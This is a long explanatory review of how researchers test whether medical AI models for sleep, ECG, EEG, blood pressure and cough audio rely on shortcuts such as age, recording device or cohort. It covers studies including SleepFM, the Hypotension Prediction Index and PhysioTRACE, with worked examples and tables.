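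In such a case, the recording may well contain a real trace of the disease, so the seven-day rule is not a reason to suspect a shortcut, but it does weaken the claim that the model predicts disease years ahead. Thapa and colleagues calculated AUROC for horizons from one to six years, but a horizon sets only the latest date at which a diagnosis counts. To distinguish early prediction from detection of existing disease whose diagnosis was recorded late, they would have to move the earliest date, for instance by excluding everyone diagnosed within two years of the recording. The horizon can also understate the model's performance, because a patient it flags who falls ill in the seventh year counts as a false alarm.

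The baseline also leaves out the reason for the referral. A doctor who sends someone for a sleep study knows about their tremor, snoring or depression, and those complaints predict later diagnoses. Thapa and colleagues note that the sensors varied between patients at the same site, depending on the type of study, so the set of sensors might indicate why the doctor ordered the study. Comparing the model with a baseline that included the referral reason, current medication and existing diagnoses would show what the recording adds to what the clinic already knows.

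Thapa and colleagues also tested SleepFM on the Sleep Heart Health Study, a US research cohort of people aged 40 and over that was not used in pretraining. They fine-tuned the model on 3,291 participants and tested it on another 2,000, with AUROCs of 0.82 for stroke, 0.85 for heart failure and 0.88 for death from cardiovascular disease. This shows that the embeddings are useful for a new group, but the prediction head was trained and tested on the same cohort, so it could have learned patterns that don't hold elsewhere. The comparison with a baseline of age and sex is more encouraging, because SleepFM did better for five of the six conditions in a group without children or young adults, who would have made the task easier.

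The researchers also tested the model on Stanford patients recorded from 2020 onwards, after the period covered by the training data. The AUROC for dementia fell from 0.87 in the main test to 0.83, and for heart failure from 0.83 to 0.80. They list this decline among the study's limitations, along with the use of referred patients and the difficulty of identifying which features of sleep drive a prediction.

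### Scoring people of similar age separately

In *Wearable Single-Lead ECG Detects Fine-Grained Structural Heart Disease Through Echo-Report Supervision*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect 13 structural heart abnormalities from one ECG lead, the kind a smartwatch records. They reported AUROC separately for each age band and each sex.

| Group | Weak left ventricle | Widened aorta |
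|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 0.912 | 0.823 |
| 50 to 64 | 0.939 | 0.617 |
| 65 to 74 | 0.961 | 0.613 |
| 75 and over | 0.855 | 0.635 |
| Men | 0.921 | 0.655 |
| Women | 0.920 | 0.685 |

The model's score for a weak left ventricle stays high in every age band, so it can't come mainly from age. For a widening of the first part of the aorta, the body's main artery, the scores in the three older bands are lower than those for men or women of all ages. This would happen if part of the overall score came from ranking older people above younger ones. The score for people under 50 doesn't fit this pattern, but it is uncertain, with an interval from 0.686 to 0.934.

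Scoring within age bands makes the estimates less precise because each band contains fewer patients. The interval for a weak ventricle in people of 75 and over runs from 0.685 to 0.978. Age also varies within each band, so a model could still gain a little by telling a 51-year-old from a 63-year-old. He and colleagues suggest that scores tend to fall with age because older hearts have other electrical faults that obscure the signs of disease. If so, lower scores in the older bands would reflect the difficulty of detecting the disease in those patients and would not be evidence against the model.

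### Which signals and sleep stages carry the prediction

Thapa and colleagues report some evidence against the view that SleepFM only estimates age. They trained a separate model on each type of signal. Brain activity was more informative about mental and neurological conditions, breathing signals about respiratory and metabolic disorders, and the ECG about circulatory disease. Combining all the signals gave the best predictions.

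A model that used only age would probably not produce this pattern. The signal that best estimated age would then best predict every disease of old age, whether it affects the brain or the heart. But the differences were small, and there were exceptions. For example, breathing signals were particularly good at predicting senile dementia. Treatment could also produce some of the pattern. Many antidepressants suppress the dreaming stage of sleep, and many heart drugs slow the pulse, so a model could detect that a patient is taking a drug from the signals of the organ it acts on.

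The sleep stages separated diseases less clearly. Most contributed about equally, though light sleep and rapid eye movement (REM) sleep contributed slightly more for some cardiovascular and neurodegenerative conditions. People with Parkinson's disease often lose the normal muscle relaxation of REM sleep years before their diagnosis, so an advantage for that stage makes sense. To test whether the model uses this sign, researchers could compare its predictions with and without the muscle signal during REM sleep alone.

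In *Foundation Models Reveal Untapped Health Information in Human Polysomnographic Sleep Data*, Coon and Ogg (2025) asked whether sleep EEG contains health information beyond the standard sleep stages. They used 11,261 recordings from 7,201 people. They sorted 30-second stretches of EEG into 100 clusters by their mix of frequencies, hid parts of each recording, and trained a network to predict which clusters the hidden parts belonged to. They then formed 500 finer clusters from the network's embeddings and trained it again.

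The network pretrained on clusters was compared with two others of the same design, one pretrained to assign the five standard sleep stages and one with no pretraining. After fine-tuning on a separate dataset of people with sleep, mood and cognitive assessments, the network pretrained on clusters made the best predictions. Its advantage over the stage-trained network suggests that the usual sleep report discards useful information within the stages.

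That comparison doesn't control for age, which was one of the things the networks predicted. *Sleep EEG foundation models reveal within-stage microstructure that improves health screening*, which used the same number of recordings and a similar method, controls for age by comparing a prediction from demographics and sleep report summaries with one that also includes the network's score. Adding the score improved the prediction. This is the same logic as adding the sign of disease to age in the worked example, and the baseline is stronger than SleepFM's because it includes the sleep report. But the outcomes, such as mood and cognition, describe people at about the time of the recording, so the result doesn't show that sleep EEG can predict a disease years before it appears.

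### An index of blood pressure that mostly tracks blood pressure

A simple predictor has been much harder to beat in the operating theatre. Low blood pressure, or hypotension, during surgery is associated with kidney and heart damage afterwards, and anaesthetists want to predict it. The Hypotension Prediction Index, a commercial algorithm from Edwards Lifesciences, predicts whether the mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) will fall below 65 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) for at least a minute in the next 5 to 15 minutes. It gives a score from 0 to 100, with treatment recommended at 85 or above.

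The Hypotension Prediction Index is based on the claim that the shape of the pressure wave in an artery changes before the pressure falls. According to *Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index*, the developers chose the 23 most predictive features of the wave from more than 2.6 million combinations. In their external validation, the index predicted hypotension five minutes ahead with an AUROC of 0.95.

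Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, found that result odd because, at one setting, the index appeared to predict more than 60% of the hypotensive events with no false alarms. Wijeysundera (2022), in an editorial on their paper, agreed that such accuracy was unlikely, since blood loss, the surgeon's movements and the anaesthetic can all lower blood pressure during an operation.

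They traced the result to how the developers had chosen their examples. A positive example was a moment 5, 10 or 15 minutes before hypotension, whatever the pressure was at that moment. A negative example was the middle of a 30-minute period in which the pressure stayed above 75 mmHg. This left out every moment when the pressure was below 75 and then recovered, so every moment in the data with a pressure below 75 was followed by hypotension.

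Invented numbers illustrate the effect. Suppose there are 100 moments before hypotension, 60 of them with a pressure below 75, and 1,000 moments not followed by hypotension, 300 of them with a pressure below 75. An alarm that goes off whenever the pressure is below 75 catches 60% of the events and stays silent in 70% of the other moments. Its AUROC, which for a yes-or-no alarm is the average of those two figures, is 0.65, and 60 of its 360 alarms are right. If someone deletes the 300 low-pressure moments that didn't lead to hypotension, the same alarm stays silent in all 700 remaining moments without later hypotension. Its AUROC rises to 0.80, and all 60 of its alarms are right.

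The deletion affected the training data as well as the test data. If a pressure below 75 always means hypotension in the training data, a model can predict those cases correctly from the current pressure alone, and using the shape of the wave can only make those predictions worse. Enevoldsen and Vistisen therefore suspected that the index was little more than the current pressure on a reversed scale. They could not check this from the algorithm's formula because it is proprietary.

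Later measurements supported them. *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients*, a review, cites a study of 100 surgical patients in which the index and the current pressure had a rank correlation of 0.99. Two scores that rank cases almost identically can't differ much in AUROC on the same data.

The published validations did little to settle the matter. Of the eight that Enevoldsen and Vistisen found, three used the original selection, and three more had similarly skewed results but didn't explain how they chose the negative examples. One avoided the problem by taking its readings five to seven minutes before both kinds of event. It found an AUROC of 0.768, though from only 77 hypotensive events. Only one study, which Vistisen co-authored, compared the index with the current blood pressure. The index did better, by 0.926 to 0.807, but only its results showed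 signs of the biased selection, and Enevoldsen and Vistisen could not tell why from the methods described.

They also describe a much cruder predictor, which draws a straight line through the current pressure and the pressure a minute ago. With the original selection, it predicted hypotension two minutes ahead with an AUROC of 0.93. Without the selection, it predicted no better than the current pressure alone.

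### Comparing the alarms directly

AUROC is of limited use to an anaesthetist, who sees one alarm at one setting. *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues, 2025) compared alarms in 91 patients, who had 448 episodes of hypotension during 21,109 minutes of surgery. The staff could not see the index during the operations. An alarm counted as correct only if it stayed on until the hypotension began.

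| Alarm | Average warning, minutes | Alarms followed by hypotension | Episodes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index at 85 or above | 2.39 | 30.6% | 1.1% |
| Index at 85 or above for 40 seconds | 2.59 | 55.6% | 1.1% |
| Pressure below 70 mmHg | 1.75 | 32.1% | 1.4% |
| Pressure below 72 mmHg | 2.23 | 27.3% | 0.8% |
| Pressure below 75 mmHg | 3.52 | 20.5% | 3.0% |

The index's immediate alarm was about as good as a plain pressure alarm set at 72 mmHg. Its pop-up alarm, which waits for 40 seconds, was right much more often. But when Rellum and colleagues made the plain alarm wait for 40 seconds too, most of the difference disappeared, so most of the advantage had come from waiting to see whether a dip would last rather than from the shape of the pressure wave.

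*Hypotension prediction index is equally effective in predicting* reports that 31.9% of the index's alarms were correct, compared with 32.9% for a threshold of 72 mmHg. It concludes that an alarm at 72 or 73 mmHg could replace the algorithm.

The developers had defended their original design by arguing that false alarms at pressures between 65 and 75 mmHg were not an important limitation and might even be useful. A doctor may want to know about a pressure of 67, but the ordinary monitor already shows it. In *Clinically framed analysis of the hypotension prediction index* (2024), Davies, Jian and colleagues, four of whom worked for Edwards Lifesciences, acknowledged that the original validation had left out this grey zone and that tests should reflect real use. They reanalysed nine earlier studies using two methods. In *The hypotension prediction index is not a validated predictor of hypotension*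 (2024), Vistisen and Enevoldsen maintained that the original data selection may have forced the algorithm to learn almost exclusively from the current pressure.

Clinical trials test something different, whether treatment guided by the index reduces hypotension. In *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm*, 99 patients received either guided treatment or standard care. The guided group had less hypotension. Its median depth below the blood pressure limit, averaged over the operation, was 0.16 mmHg, compared with 0.50 mmHg under standard care. The guided group also spent more time with high blood pressure. Two of the three other trials that Enevoldsen and Vistisen reviewed also found less hypotension, but the largest found no difference.

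Even a clear benefit from using the index would not show that it predicts anything beyond what blood pressure alone predicts. Staff might have acted just as early with an alarm set at 72 mmHg, and a trial would need a group with that alarm to find out. Less hypotension also doesn't necessarily mean healthier patients. *Hemodynamic management guided by the hypotension* (2025) reports a trial in 28 hospitals that tested whether guidance by the index reduces kidney injury after abdominal surgery. A published comment on that trial, *Beyond the numbers* (2026), calls protecting the kidneys an "elusive promise".

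The index uses biology in one sense, because a falling pressure is a real state of the body and often the beginning of the event the index predicts. But the evidence contradicts the claim that the index detects an earlier warning in the shape of the wave.

### Coughs, speech and COVID-19

A baseline is easy to choose when a single number on a monitor might explain the model's predictions. Often several variables might explain them, and researchers then use matching. They pair each person who has the disease with an otherwise similar person who doesn't, discard anyone without a match, and test the model on the pairs.

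During the pandemic, several groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 from a person's cough or voice. Coppock and colleagues tested this for the UK government in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening over simple symptoms checkers* (2024). They collected recordings from almost 68,000 people, about 23,500 of whom had tested positive. The volunteers came from the national testing service, which people mostly used when they felt ill, and from a survey that tested a random sample of the population. As a result, infection and symptoms were more strongly correlated among the volunteers than they would be among people who all had the same reason to be tested.

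When Coppock and colleagues matched infected and uninfected people on characteristics such as their reported symptoms, the network's AUROC fell from about 0.85 to about 0.62. Asking people about their symptoms predicted infection better than the audio did.

A small example shows how matching produces such a drop. Suppose a study has 1,000 infected people, 800 of whom have a cough, and 1,000 uninfected people, 200 of whom do. A network that detects coughing, whatever its cause, has an AUROC of

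0.5 + (0.8 − 0.2)/2 = 0.80

Suppose each infected person is then paired with an uninfected person who has the same cough status. The 800 infected people who cough have only 200 possible partners, as do the 800 uninfected people who don't cough, so matching produces 400 pairs. Half of the infected and half of the uninfected people in these pairs cough, and the network's AUROC is 0.5. A network that could tell a COVID-19 cough from any other would still score above 0.5, because matching on whether people cough doesn't remove differences between their coughs.

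### When matching removes real signal

COVID-19 causes coughing, so a network that detects coughing has picked up a real effect of the disease, though not one specific to it. Matching on cough removes this effect along with the bias from recruitment. The figure of 0.62 therefore measures roughly how much the sound reveals beyond what people could have reported themselves, rather than how much of the original score came from biology. The first quantity is more useful for a screening test, because asking about symptoms costs almost nothing.

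Matching can mislead when the question is about mechanism. Suppose 40% of heart-failure patients and 10% of other people have a wide QRS complex. A model that uses only this sign has an AUROC of 0.65. If a researcher matches the two groups on QRS width, the AUROC drops to 0.5 and the model appears to have learned nothing, even though it was using one of the best-understood effects of a failing heart.

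The choice of characteristics to match on therefore depends on whether they precede the disease or result from it. Age and sex precede it, so matching on them removes a proxy and keeps the effects of the disease. Symptoms, medication and laboratory results are often consequences of the disease, so matching on them removes part of what the model is supposed to detect. Some characteristics are both cause and effect. Excess weight, for example, can cause sleep apnoea, and poor sleep may in turn lead to weight gain. Matching on weight then removes some effects of the disease, while not matching leaves weight as a proxy, so reporting both results gives a range.

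Matching groups on date of birth is safe, but matching them on the age that a network estimates from the ECG, or removing that estimate from the embedding, could also remove some of the disease signal.

Matching also changes the group under study. In the cough example, 1,200 of the 2,000 people have no partner and drop out, including most of the infected people who cough. Only half of the remaining infected people have a cough, which is unusual. A network's score on this group differs from the score it would get in a clinic. The share of its alarms that are correct is an even worse guide to its performance there, because matching fixes the proportion of infected people at one half.

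The same method would give a sharper test of the Hypotension Prediction Index. Researchers could compare only moments with the same current pressure, say 73 mmHg, and check whether the index is higher when hypotension follows. The anaesthetist can already see the current pressure, so the test should hold it constant. Given the rank correlation of 0.99, the index may vary very little once pressure is fixed.

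Matching can only remove differences that researchers measured. If infected people tended to record themselves in bed and uninfected people at a desk, their recordings would still differ in background noise after matching on age, sex and symptoms. The remaining AUROC of 0.62 could come from a faint effect of the virus on the voice, from symptoms that people didn't report, or from how they made the recordings.

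## Tests of whether a model relies on how the signal was recorded

The way a hospital or study records its ECGs may also leave unmeasured differences in the trace. In a 2026 paper in *Biomedical Signal Processing and Control*, Mørch-Pedersen, Nørregaard and Graff trained a network on 70,075 twelve-lead ECGs from four Danish cohorts and the UK Biobank, a British research cohort, to identify which cohort each ECG came from. The network was right 93.4% of the time.

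Its F1 score was lower, at 77.1%. F1 depends on how many of a cohort's ECGs the network finds and how often it is right when it names that cohort. It is less sensitive than accuracy to unequal group sizes, so the gap suggests the network recognised the larger cohorts more reliably than the smaller ones.

Mørch-Pedersen and colleagues could not attribute the result to any factor they knew of, including the ECG device, its software, and the participants' age, sex and other illnesses. Because the cause is unknown, the differences are hard to remove by matching patients or standardising machines.

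### When pooling cohorts inflates a result

Recognising which cohort a recording came from helps a network predict the label only if the label is more common in some cohorts than in others. Mørch-Pedersen and colleagues tested this with sex, which is easy to predict from an ECG, and diabetes, which is hard. They also compared outcomes that were equally common in every cohort with outcomes that were not. They found that pooling cohorts inflated results only when the outcome was both hard to predict and more common in some cohorts.

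An invented example shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a researcher pools two cohorts of 1,000 people, and 30% of people in cohort A have a disease, compared with 10% in cohort B. Cohort A then contains 300 of the 400 people with the disease and 700 of the 1,600 without it. A network that recognises only the cohort has an AUROC of

0.5 + (300/400 − 700/1,600)/2 = 0.66

Suppose the ECG also contains a sign of the disease. A faint sign appears in 40% of people with the disease and 30% of those without it, while a strong sign appears in 95% and 5%, respectively.

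| Sign of disease in the ECG | AUROC within each cohort | AUROC in the pooled data, using the sign and the cohort |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Faint | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Strong | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Recognising the cohort gives a nearly useless model a moderately good score, but adds almost nothing to the score of a model that already detects the disease well. If the disease were equally common in both cohorts, the two columns would be the same.

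Mørch-Pedersen and colleagues say that researchers can measure the strength of the bias directly and use it to estimate an unbiased result. They recommend training a baseline model to separate the cohorts. In the example, such a baseline would show that a network can reach 0.66 without any sign of disease, so 0.68 is much less impressive than it looks. But the difference of 0.02 understates the effect of the faint sign, which adds 0.05 within a cohort. Scoring the cohorts separately gives a clearer answer when each has enough cases.

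The baseline measures how much a disease model could gain from recognising the cohort. It doesn't show whether a particular model relies on doing so.

### What external validation and decodability leave open

Suppose an embedding contains just two numbers: z₁, which measures the width of the QRS complex, and z₂, which is 1 for the portable machine and 0 for the clinic machine. Two hospitals train different task heads on it:

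score at hospital A = 2z₁

score at hospital B = z₁ + z₂

A classifier given the embedding can identify the recording machine with perfect accuracy, but only hospital B's score depends on the machine. Decodability tests use only the embedding, which is the same at both hospitals, so they can't distinguish between the two hospitals' prediction heads.

External validation tests the head, but it changes the patients, the doctors' habits and the machines all at once. *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer from hospital to point-of-care devices* (2026) compares eight ECG models that each received one randomly chosen lead. On the CODE 15% benchmark, the paper's own model, RELAY, had an AUROC of 95.9%. The foundation model ECGFounder had 94.6%, and HuBERT-ECG had 51.7%, which is close to guessing. On the full set of labels in PTB-XL, a public collection of German ECGs, RELAY scored highest,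 at 74.4%.

These results help someone choose an encoder for a device with few leads, but they don't show why a model did well or badly. A model may fail because it learned signs of disease that are visible only in the other eleven leads, or succeed by using a shortcut that is visible in any lead.

A researcher with data from several hospitals can also hold out one hospital at a time, the approach that *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (2024) evaluates. This is a stricter test than splitting the pooled recordings at random, but it still gives a single score that combines the effects of everything that differs between hospitals. *Looking Beyond Accuracy* (2026) criticizes benchmarks of ECG foundation models for concentrating on such scores, and adds an analysis of the embeddings. That analysis can show how an encoder arranges its recordings,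 but not which parts of the arrangement a given prediction head uses.

If decodability and transfer at least predicted each other, researchers might have more reason to trust either as a warning sign. *PhysioTRACE*, by Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues, tested this on several EEG and ECG encoders. It measures decodability in bits:

information about provenance = average of log₂ [ q(u|h) / q₀(u) ]

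u is the true recording condition and h is the embedding. A simple linear classifier, called a probe, assigns probability q to the true condition, and q₀ is that condition's share of the training data. With three equally common conditions, a probe that assigns 90% probability to the true one gains log₂(0.9/0.333), or 1.43 bits, out of a maximum of 1.58.

The EEG recordings came from three experiments on the P300, a brain response that some spelling devices use, and the ECGs came from three groups of sites in PTB-XL. To measure transfer, Mussabayeva and colleagues trained a head on data from one experiment or group of sites and tested it on data from another. Some of the encoders were existing foundation models (CBraMod, ECGFounder and MERL), and the team trained the others itself.

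| Data | Encoder | Information about provenance, bits | AUROC in other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Trained only on the task | 0.485 | 0.816 |
| EEG | Trained to fill in hidden stretches | 0.917 | 0.628 |
| EEG | CBraMod | 0.966 | 0.547 |
| ECG | Trained only on the task | 0.034 | 0.894 |
| ECG | Trained to fill in hidden stretches | 0.007 | 0.706 |
| ECG | ECGFounder | 0.284 | 0.859 |
| ECG | MERL | 0.342 | 0.874 |

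In the EEG data, the encoders that revealed most about the recording transferred worst. In the ECG data, the encoder that revealed least transferred worst, and MERL, which revealed most, transferred well. A comparison on sleep recordings gave no consistent order either. How much an encoder reveals about the recording and how well it transfers therefore need to be measured separately.

The EEG comparison is less precise than it may appear, because its 15,312 test trials came from only four people. When Mussabayeva and colleagues treated the trials as independent, 27 of the 28 pairs of EEG encoders seemed to differ in how much provenance they revealed, but only 9 pairs did when the researchers treated the people as the independent units.

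### Changing how strongly a model encodes age

To test whether a head relies on a piece of information, a researcher has to change that information and see what happens to the predictions. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) did this for medical images by varying how much information about a patient's age the encoder retained.

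Brown and colleagues trained a network with one encoder and two heads, one that predicted a disease from a chest X-ray and one that predicted age. During training, each head sends corrections back to the encoder. Multiplying the age head's corrections by a positive number makes the encoder retain more information about age, while a negative number makes it learn to discard that information. They used 25 multipliers and trained five models with each, 125 in all.

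They then froze each encoder and trained a new head to estimate age from it. A smaller error meant that the model encoded age more strongly. A network trained only to estimate age had an average error of 6.4 years, compared with 13.6 years for always guessing the average age. They also measured how much each model's rates of correct and false alarms varied with the patient's age, and called this variation unfairness. If models that encode age more strongly are also less fair, age is probably contributing to the unfairness.

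The method was checked with two altered training sets for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The biased set excluded mainly older patients without the disease and younger patients with it, which widened the age gap between the two groups. The balanced set had no age difference between them.

| Training data | Age gap between patients with and without effusion | AUROC | Correlation between age error and unfairness |
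|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.224 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.668 |
| Balanced | Removed | 0.883 | 0.116 (not significant) |

A negative correlation means that models that estimated age less accurately were fairer. The correlation was strongest where the researchers had strengthened the link between age and disease, and disappeared where they had removed it. The biased models also had the highest AUROC, so someone choosing a model only by its performance would have preferred them.

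The experiment also gives direct evidence that a head can read age equally well from the encoders of two models that rely on age to very different degrees when predicting disease. Among models that estimated age with errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years, performance differed by about 1.6% per decade of age for those trained on the balanced data and by 47% for those trained on the biased data.

Brown and colleagues found a similar pattern for race in a model that detected enlarged hearts. Models that encoded race more strongly were less fair, and some of the fairer models were as accurate as the original.

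Their last example was a model that detected acne in skin photographs. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the model encoded age strongly, and its performance varied by up to 53% per decade of age. Changing how strongly the model encoded age had no significant effect on fairness, so they concluded that an age shortcut did not cause the variation. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the correlation between encoding strength and fairness was −0.177 (p = 0.07), close to the −0.224 that they counted as a shortcut in the original X-ray data.

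Brown and colleagues call an attribute a shortcut if its influence on a model affects fairness without much improving performance. This definition covers real bodily states such as age as well as traces of the recording machine. It also means the method can miss some kinds of reliance. If a network predicted heart failure from whether the portable machine was used, and did so equally for young and old patients, a fairness measure based on age would not detect it. To detect it, a researcher would have to vary how strongly the network encoded the type of machine, then test the network on data where the machine was no longer correlated with disease.

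The method also requires training the encoder many times, which a hospital that buys a finished foundation model can't do. Testing the head alone is more practical, and changing the head may often be enough. PhysioTRACE cites Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), who found that standard networks often already contain the features needed to avoid a shortcut, and that retraining only the last layer makes use of them.

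### Reversing the link between device and disease

PhysioTRACE leaves the encoder unchanged and changes the association between recording condition and disease in the test data. Its four steps are Recover, Stress, Intervene and Verify. Recover measures, in bits, how much information about the recording can be decoded from the embedding, which shows whether there is any for a head to use. This measurement does not affect the verdict.

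For Stress, the researcher trains two linear heads on the same embeddings. The exposed head learns from data in which the recording condition is correlated with the disease, and the control head learns from the same data reweighted so that the two are independent. The researcher then freezes both heads.

The researcher next reweights the test recordings so that the association runs the other way. Suppose there are 1,000 of them:

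| | Portable machine | Clinic machine |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 400 | 100 |
| No heart failure | 100 | 400 |

If each recording in the groups of 400 is given a weight of one quarter, and each recording in the groups of 100 a weight of four, the weighted totals swap. After weighting, 400 of the 500 people with heart failure have a recording from the clinic machine. Half the people still have heart failure, half the recordings still come from the portable machine, and the traces are unchanged, whereas a new hospital would have changed all three.

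For each head, the researcher calculates how much AUROC drops:

D = AUROC with the original association − AUROC with the reversed association

The excess vulnerability is the extra amount that the exposed head loses:

G = D(exposed head) − D(control head)

The control head's drop in AUROC must be subtracted because reweighting can lower the AUROC even of a head that never had an association to exploit. Suppose patients on the portable machine are sicker than those on the clinic machine, even among people with the same diagnosis. Any reasonable head will then give them higher scores, and its AUROC will fall when most of the portable recordings come from people without heart failure. In PhysioTRACE's test on ECGFounder, the exposed head's AUROC dropped by 0.065, from 0.943 to 0.878, but most of that drop also occurred in the control head, which fell by 0.041, from 0.936 to 0.895.

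### Removing what the head relies on

If G is at least 0.01 in the ECG tests, and clearly above zero, the researcher moves on to Intervene, which removes the part of the embedding that carries the recording condition. In coordinates centred on the average and rescaled so that every direction varies equally, removing a direction u from an embedding z means computing

new z = z − (u·z)u

For example, if z = (3, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), then u·z is 2.6 and the new embedding is (1.44, −1.08), which has no component along u. The two heads stay the same, so any change in G comes from the removed component.

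The right direction is difficult to find. If the researcher has the same recording under several conditions, the average differences between the versions give the direction without needing diagnoses. In ordinary hospital data, sicker patients are recorded on one machine, so a probe for the machine will partly detect the disease. Mussabayeva and colleagues therefore subtract each diagnosis group's average embedding first, then look for the direction that separates the machines in what is left.

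The projection comes from earlier methods for erasing a property from an embedding, which assume that the property should be removed. In medical data, erasing everything that separates two hospitals could also erase real differences between their patients, so PhysioTRACE adds a check on the repair, called Verify. A repair passes only if removing the chosen direction reduces G by more than removing any of a set of random directions does. The repaired model's ordinary AUROC must also stay within a margin that the researcher set beforehand, 0.02 for the EEG tests and 0.01 for the ECG tests, even at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval.

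There are three possible verdicts: no reliance, reliance with an acceptable repair, and reliance without one.

### A planted shortcut in EEG

Mussabayeva and colleagues first tried the procedure on a shortcut they had deliberately introduced. Each EEG channel measures voltage relative to a reference, which software can change after the recording is made. They made three versions of every recording in a clinical EEG collection, using as the reference the average of the electrodes, an electrode at the top of the head, or the linked ears. All three versions had the same underlying brain activity and the same diagnosis.

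To train the exposed head, the researchers made one reference account for 60% of the abnormal recordings. Because each reference made up a third of the training data, that reference accounted for about 7% of the normal recordings. They repeated this with each reference as the shortcut. They tested ten encoders, five trained only to detect abnormal recordings and five also trained to reconstruct hidden parts of the signal.

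For one normal recording, for example, the exposed head estimated a 76% probability of abnormality with the average reference, which served as the shortcut, but 14% and 19% with the other two references. The control head's estimates were between 32% and 36% for all three.

Across 185 test recordings, G averaged 0.197 for the encoders trained only on the task and 0.225 for those that also reconstructed the signal. In the second group, switching only the reference changed the exposed head's decision for 44.5% of recordings, compared with 13.8% for the control head.

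Three references can differ in at most two independent ways, so the researchers removed a two-dimensional component. G dropped to −0.001 and 0.001 for the two groups, while removing random two-dimensional components left it almost unchanged. For the encoders that also reconstructed the signal, a new probe then identified the reference only 36% of the time, down from 92% and close to the 33% expected from guessing. The models' ordinary AUROC changed by less than 0.002, whether the training and test recordings had the same reference or different ones.

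This last result shows why a standard transfer test would have missed the shortcut. That test trains a head on recordings with one reference and tests it on recordings with another. Because all the training recordings have the same reference, the head can't learn to link reference to diagnosis. The problem arises when a hospital trains on a mixture of recordings in which the reference is correlated with the diagnosis, as it often is in real data from several machines.

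The reconstruction encoders had a slightly higher G, but this doesn't show that learning to reconstruct a signal makes a model more dependent on shortcuts. In one of the five pairs of encoders, the heads had very different training settings, which could explain some of the difference. The experiment also used only one network design and a shortcut much cleaner than most shortcuts in hospital data.

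### Real ECG devices

For a more realistic test, Mussabayeva and colleagues used 8,888 ECGs from 7,237 patients at one PTB-XL site, recorded on the site's two most common devices. Normal ECGs made up 82% of the recordings from one device and 29% of those from the other. The researchers tested normal-versus-abnormal classifiers built on two frozen encoders: ECGFounder, pretrained on more than 10 million recordings, and CLEF-Small, which uses a single lead. They also tested ECGFounder on recordings from two devices at another site, where device and diagnosis had almost no association.

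| | ECGFounder | CLEF-Small | ECGFounder, weakly associated devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for identifying the device among people with the same diagnosis | 0.959 | 0.897 | Not applicable |
| G | 0.023 | 0.060 | 0.00007 |
| G after removing one direction | 0.002 | 0.022 | Not applicable |
| Change in ordinary AUROC | −0.004 | −0.039 | Not applicable |
| Verdict | Reliance, repair accepted | Reliance, repair refused | No reliance |

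As a control, the researchers reweighted the test data for the weakly associated pair as strongly as for the main pair, and G stayed near zero. So the reweighting doesn't create a vulnerability where the head had no association to learn.

The first two columns also show that a model can rely less on the device even when the device is easier to identify from its embedding. A probe identified the device more accurately from ECGFounder's embedding than from CLEF-Small's, but the head on CLEF-Small was more than twice as vulnerable.

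Removing one direction reduced ECGFounder's G by 91%, more than removing any of 100 random directions did. The exposed head's AUROC was then about 0.91 whether the association was intact, absent or reversed. A hospital where the association still holds would see only a drop in AUROC, from 0.943 to about 0.91, if it tested the repaired model on data from its own wards.

CLEF-Small's repair removed 63% of G and also outperformed all the random directions, but it lowered AUROC by 0.039, more than the tolerated loss of 0.01. Erasing device information by default would therefore have made this model worse. After the repair, the head did better with the association reversed (0.847) than with the original one (0.805), which suggests that the repair removed information about the disease as well as the device.

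A G of 0.023 is also modest in practice. Reversing an association is an extreme change, and hospitals are more likely to see it weaken. When the association was absent, the ECGFounder head that had learned it scored 0.910, compared with 0.914 for the control head. For CLEF-Small, the scores were 0.845 and 0.856. The two heads that had learned the association scored 0.033 and 0.058 lower than they did under the original association, but the control heads also dropped by 0.022 and 0.028.

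### What the word "device" covers

In PTB-XL, the recording device is correlated with when the ECG was recorded and who the patient was, so "device" is a poor description of what these heads relied on. A hospital uses one model of ECG machine for some years and then buys another, and over the same period its patients, its referral habits and the way its doctors label ECGs may all change.

Mussabayeva and colleagues trained a head on only age, sex and the year of the recording, with no ECG. Its G was 0.061, making it as vulnerable as the head on CLEF-Small and more vulnerable than the one on ECGFounder, even though it could not have detected a filter or electrical noise. The test therefore can't distinguish reliance on hardware from reliance on the kind of patient recorded on each machine.

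The researchers repeated the test using only recordings from 1990 to 1999, when both devices were in use. ECGFounder's G fell to 0.014, which was 0.004 above that of the comparison head, which used age, sex and year. CLEF-Small's G was 0.050, or 0.040 above the comparison head's. CLEF-Small may therefore encode information about the device or the hospital's workflow that age, sex and year don't capture, while ECGFounder shows little sign of this. But the comparison head was linear in those three variables, so it could have missed more complicated changes over time.

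In another check, they kept only the ECGs whose diagnosis a human had validated. G fell to 0.002 for ECGFounder and 0.006 for CLEF-Small, both below the 0.01 that they had chosen as meaningful. This may be because unvalidated labels differ between the machines, so the heads partly learned differences in labelling. But the subset is too small to confirm this or rule it out, because one combination of device and diagnosis had as few as seven ECGs in a test set.

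This makes it harder to tell a shortcut from a proxy, because a single value of G can include reliance on both the machine's noise and the patients' age, which happens to differ between the machines. Comparing the result with that of a head that uses only known facts about the patients, like the age and sex baselines for sleep models, gives a rough idea of how much each contributes.

### Where the test stops

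Mussabayeva and colleagues caution that an accepted repair applies only to the association they tested and doesn't make a model safe under every change in practice. They tested only classification, so a model that predicts when a disease will begin would need a different version of the procedure. Their EEG split kept all versions of a recording together, but they can't confirm that it also kept each patient's recordings together.

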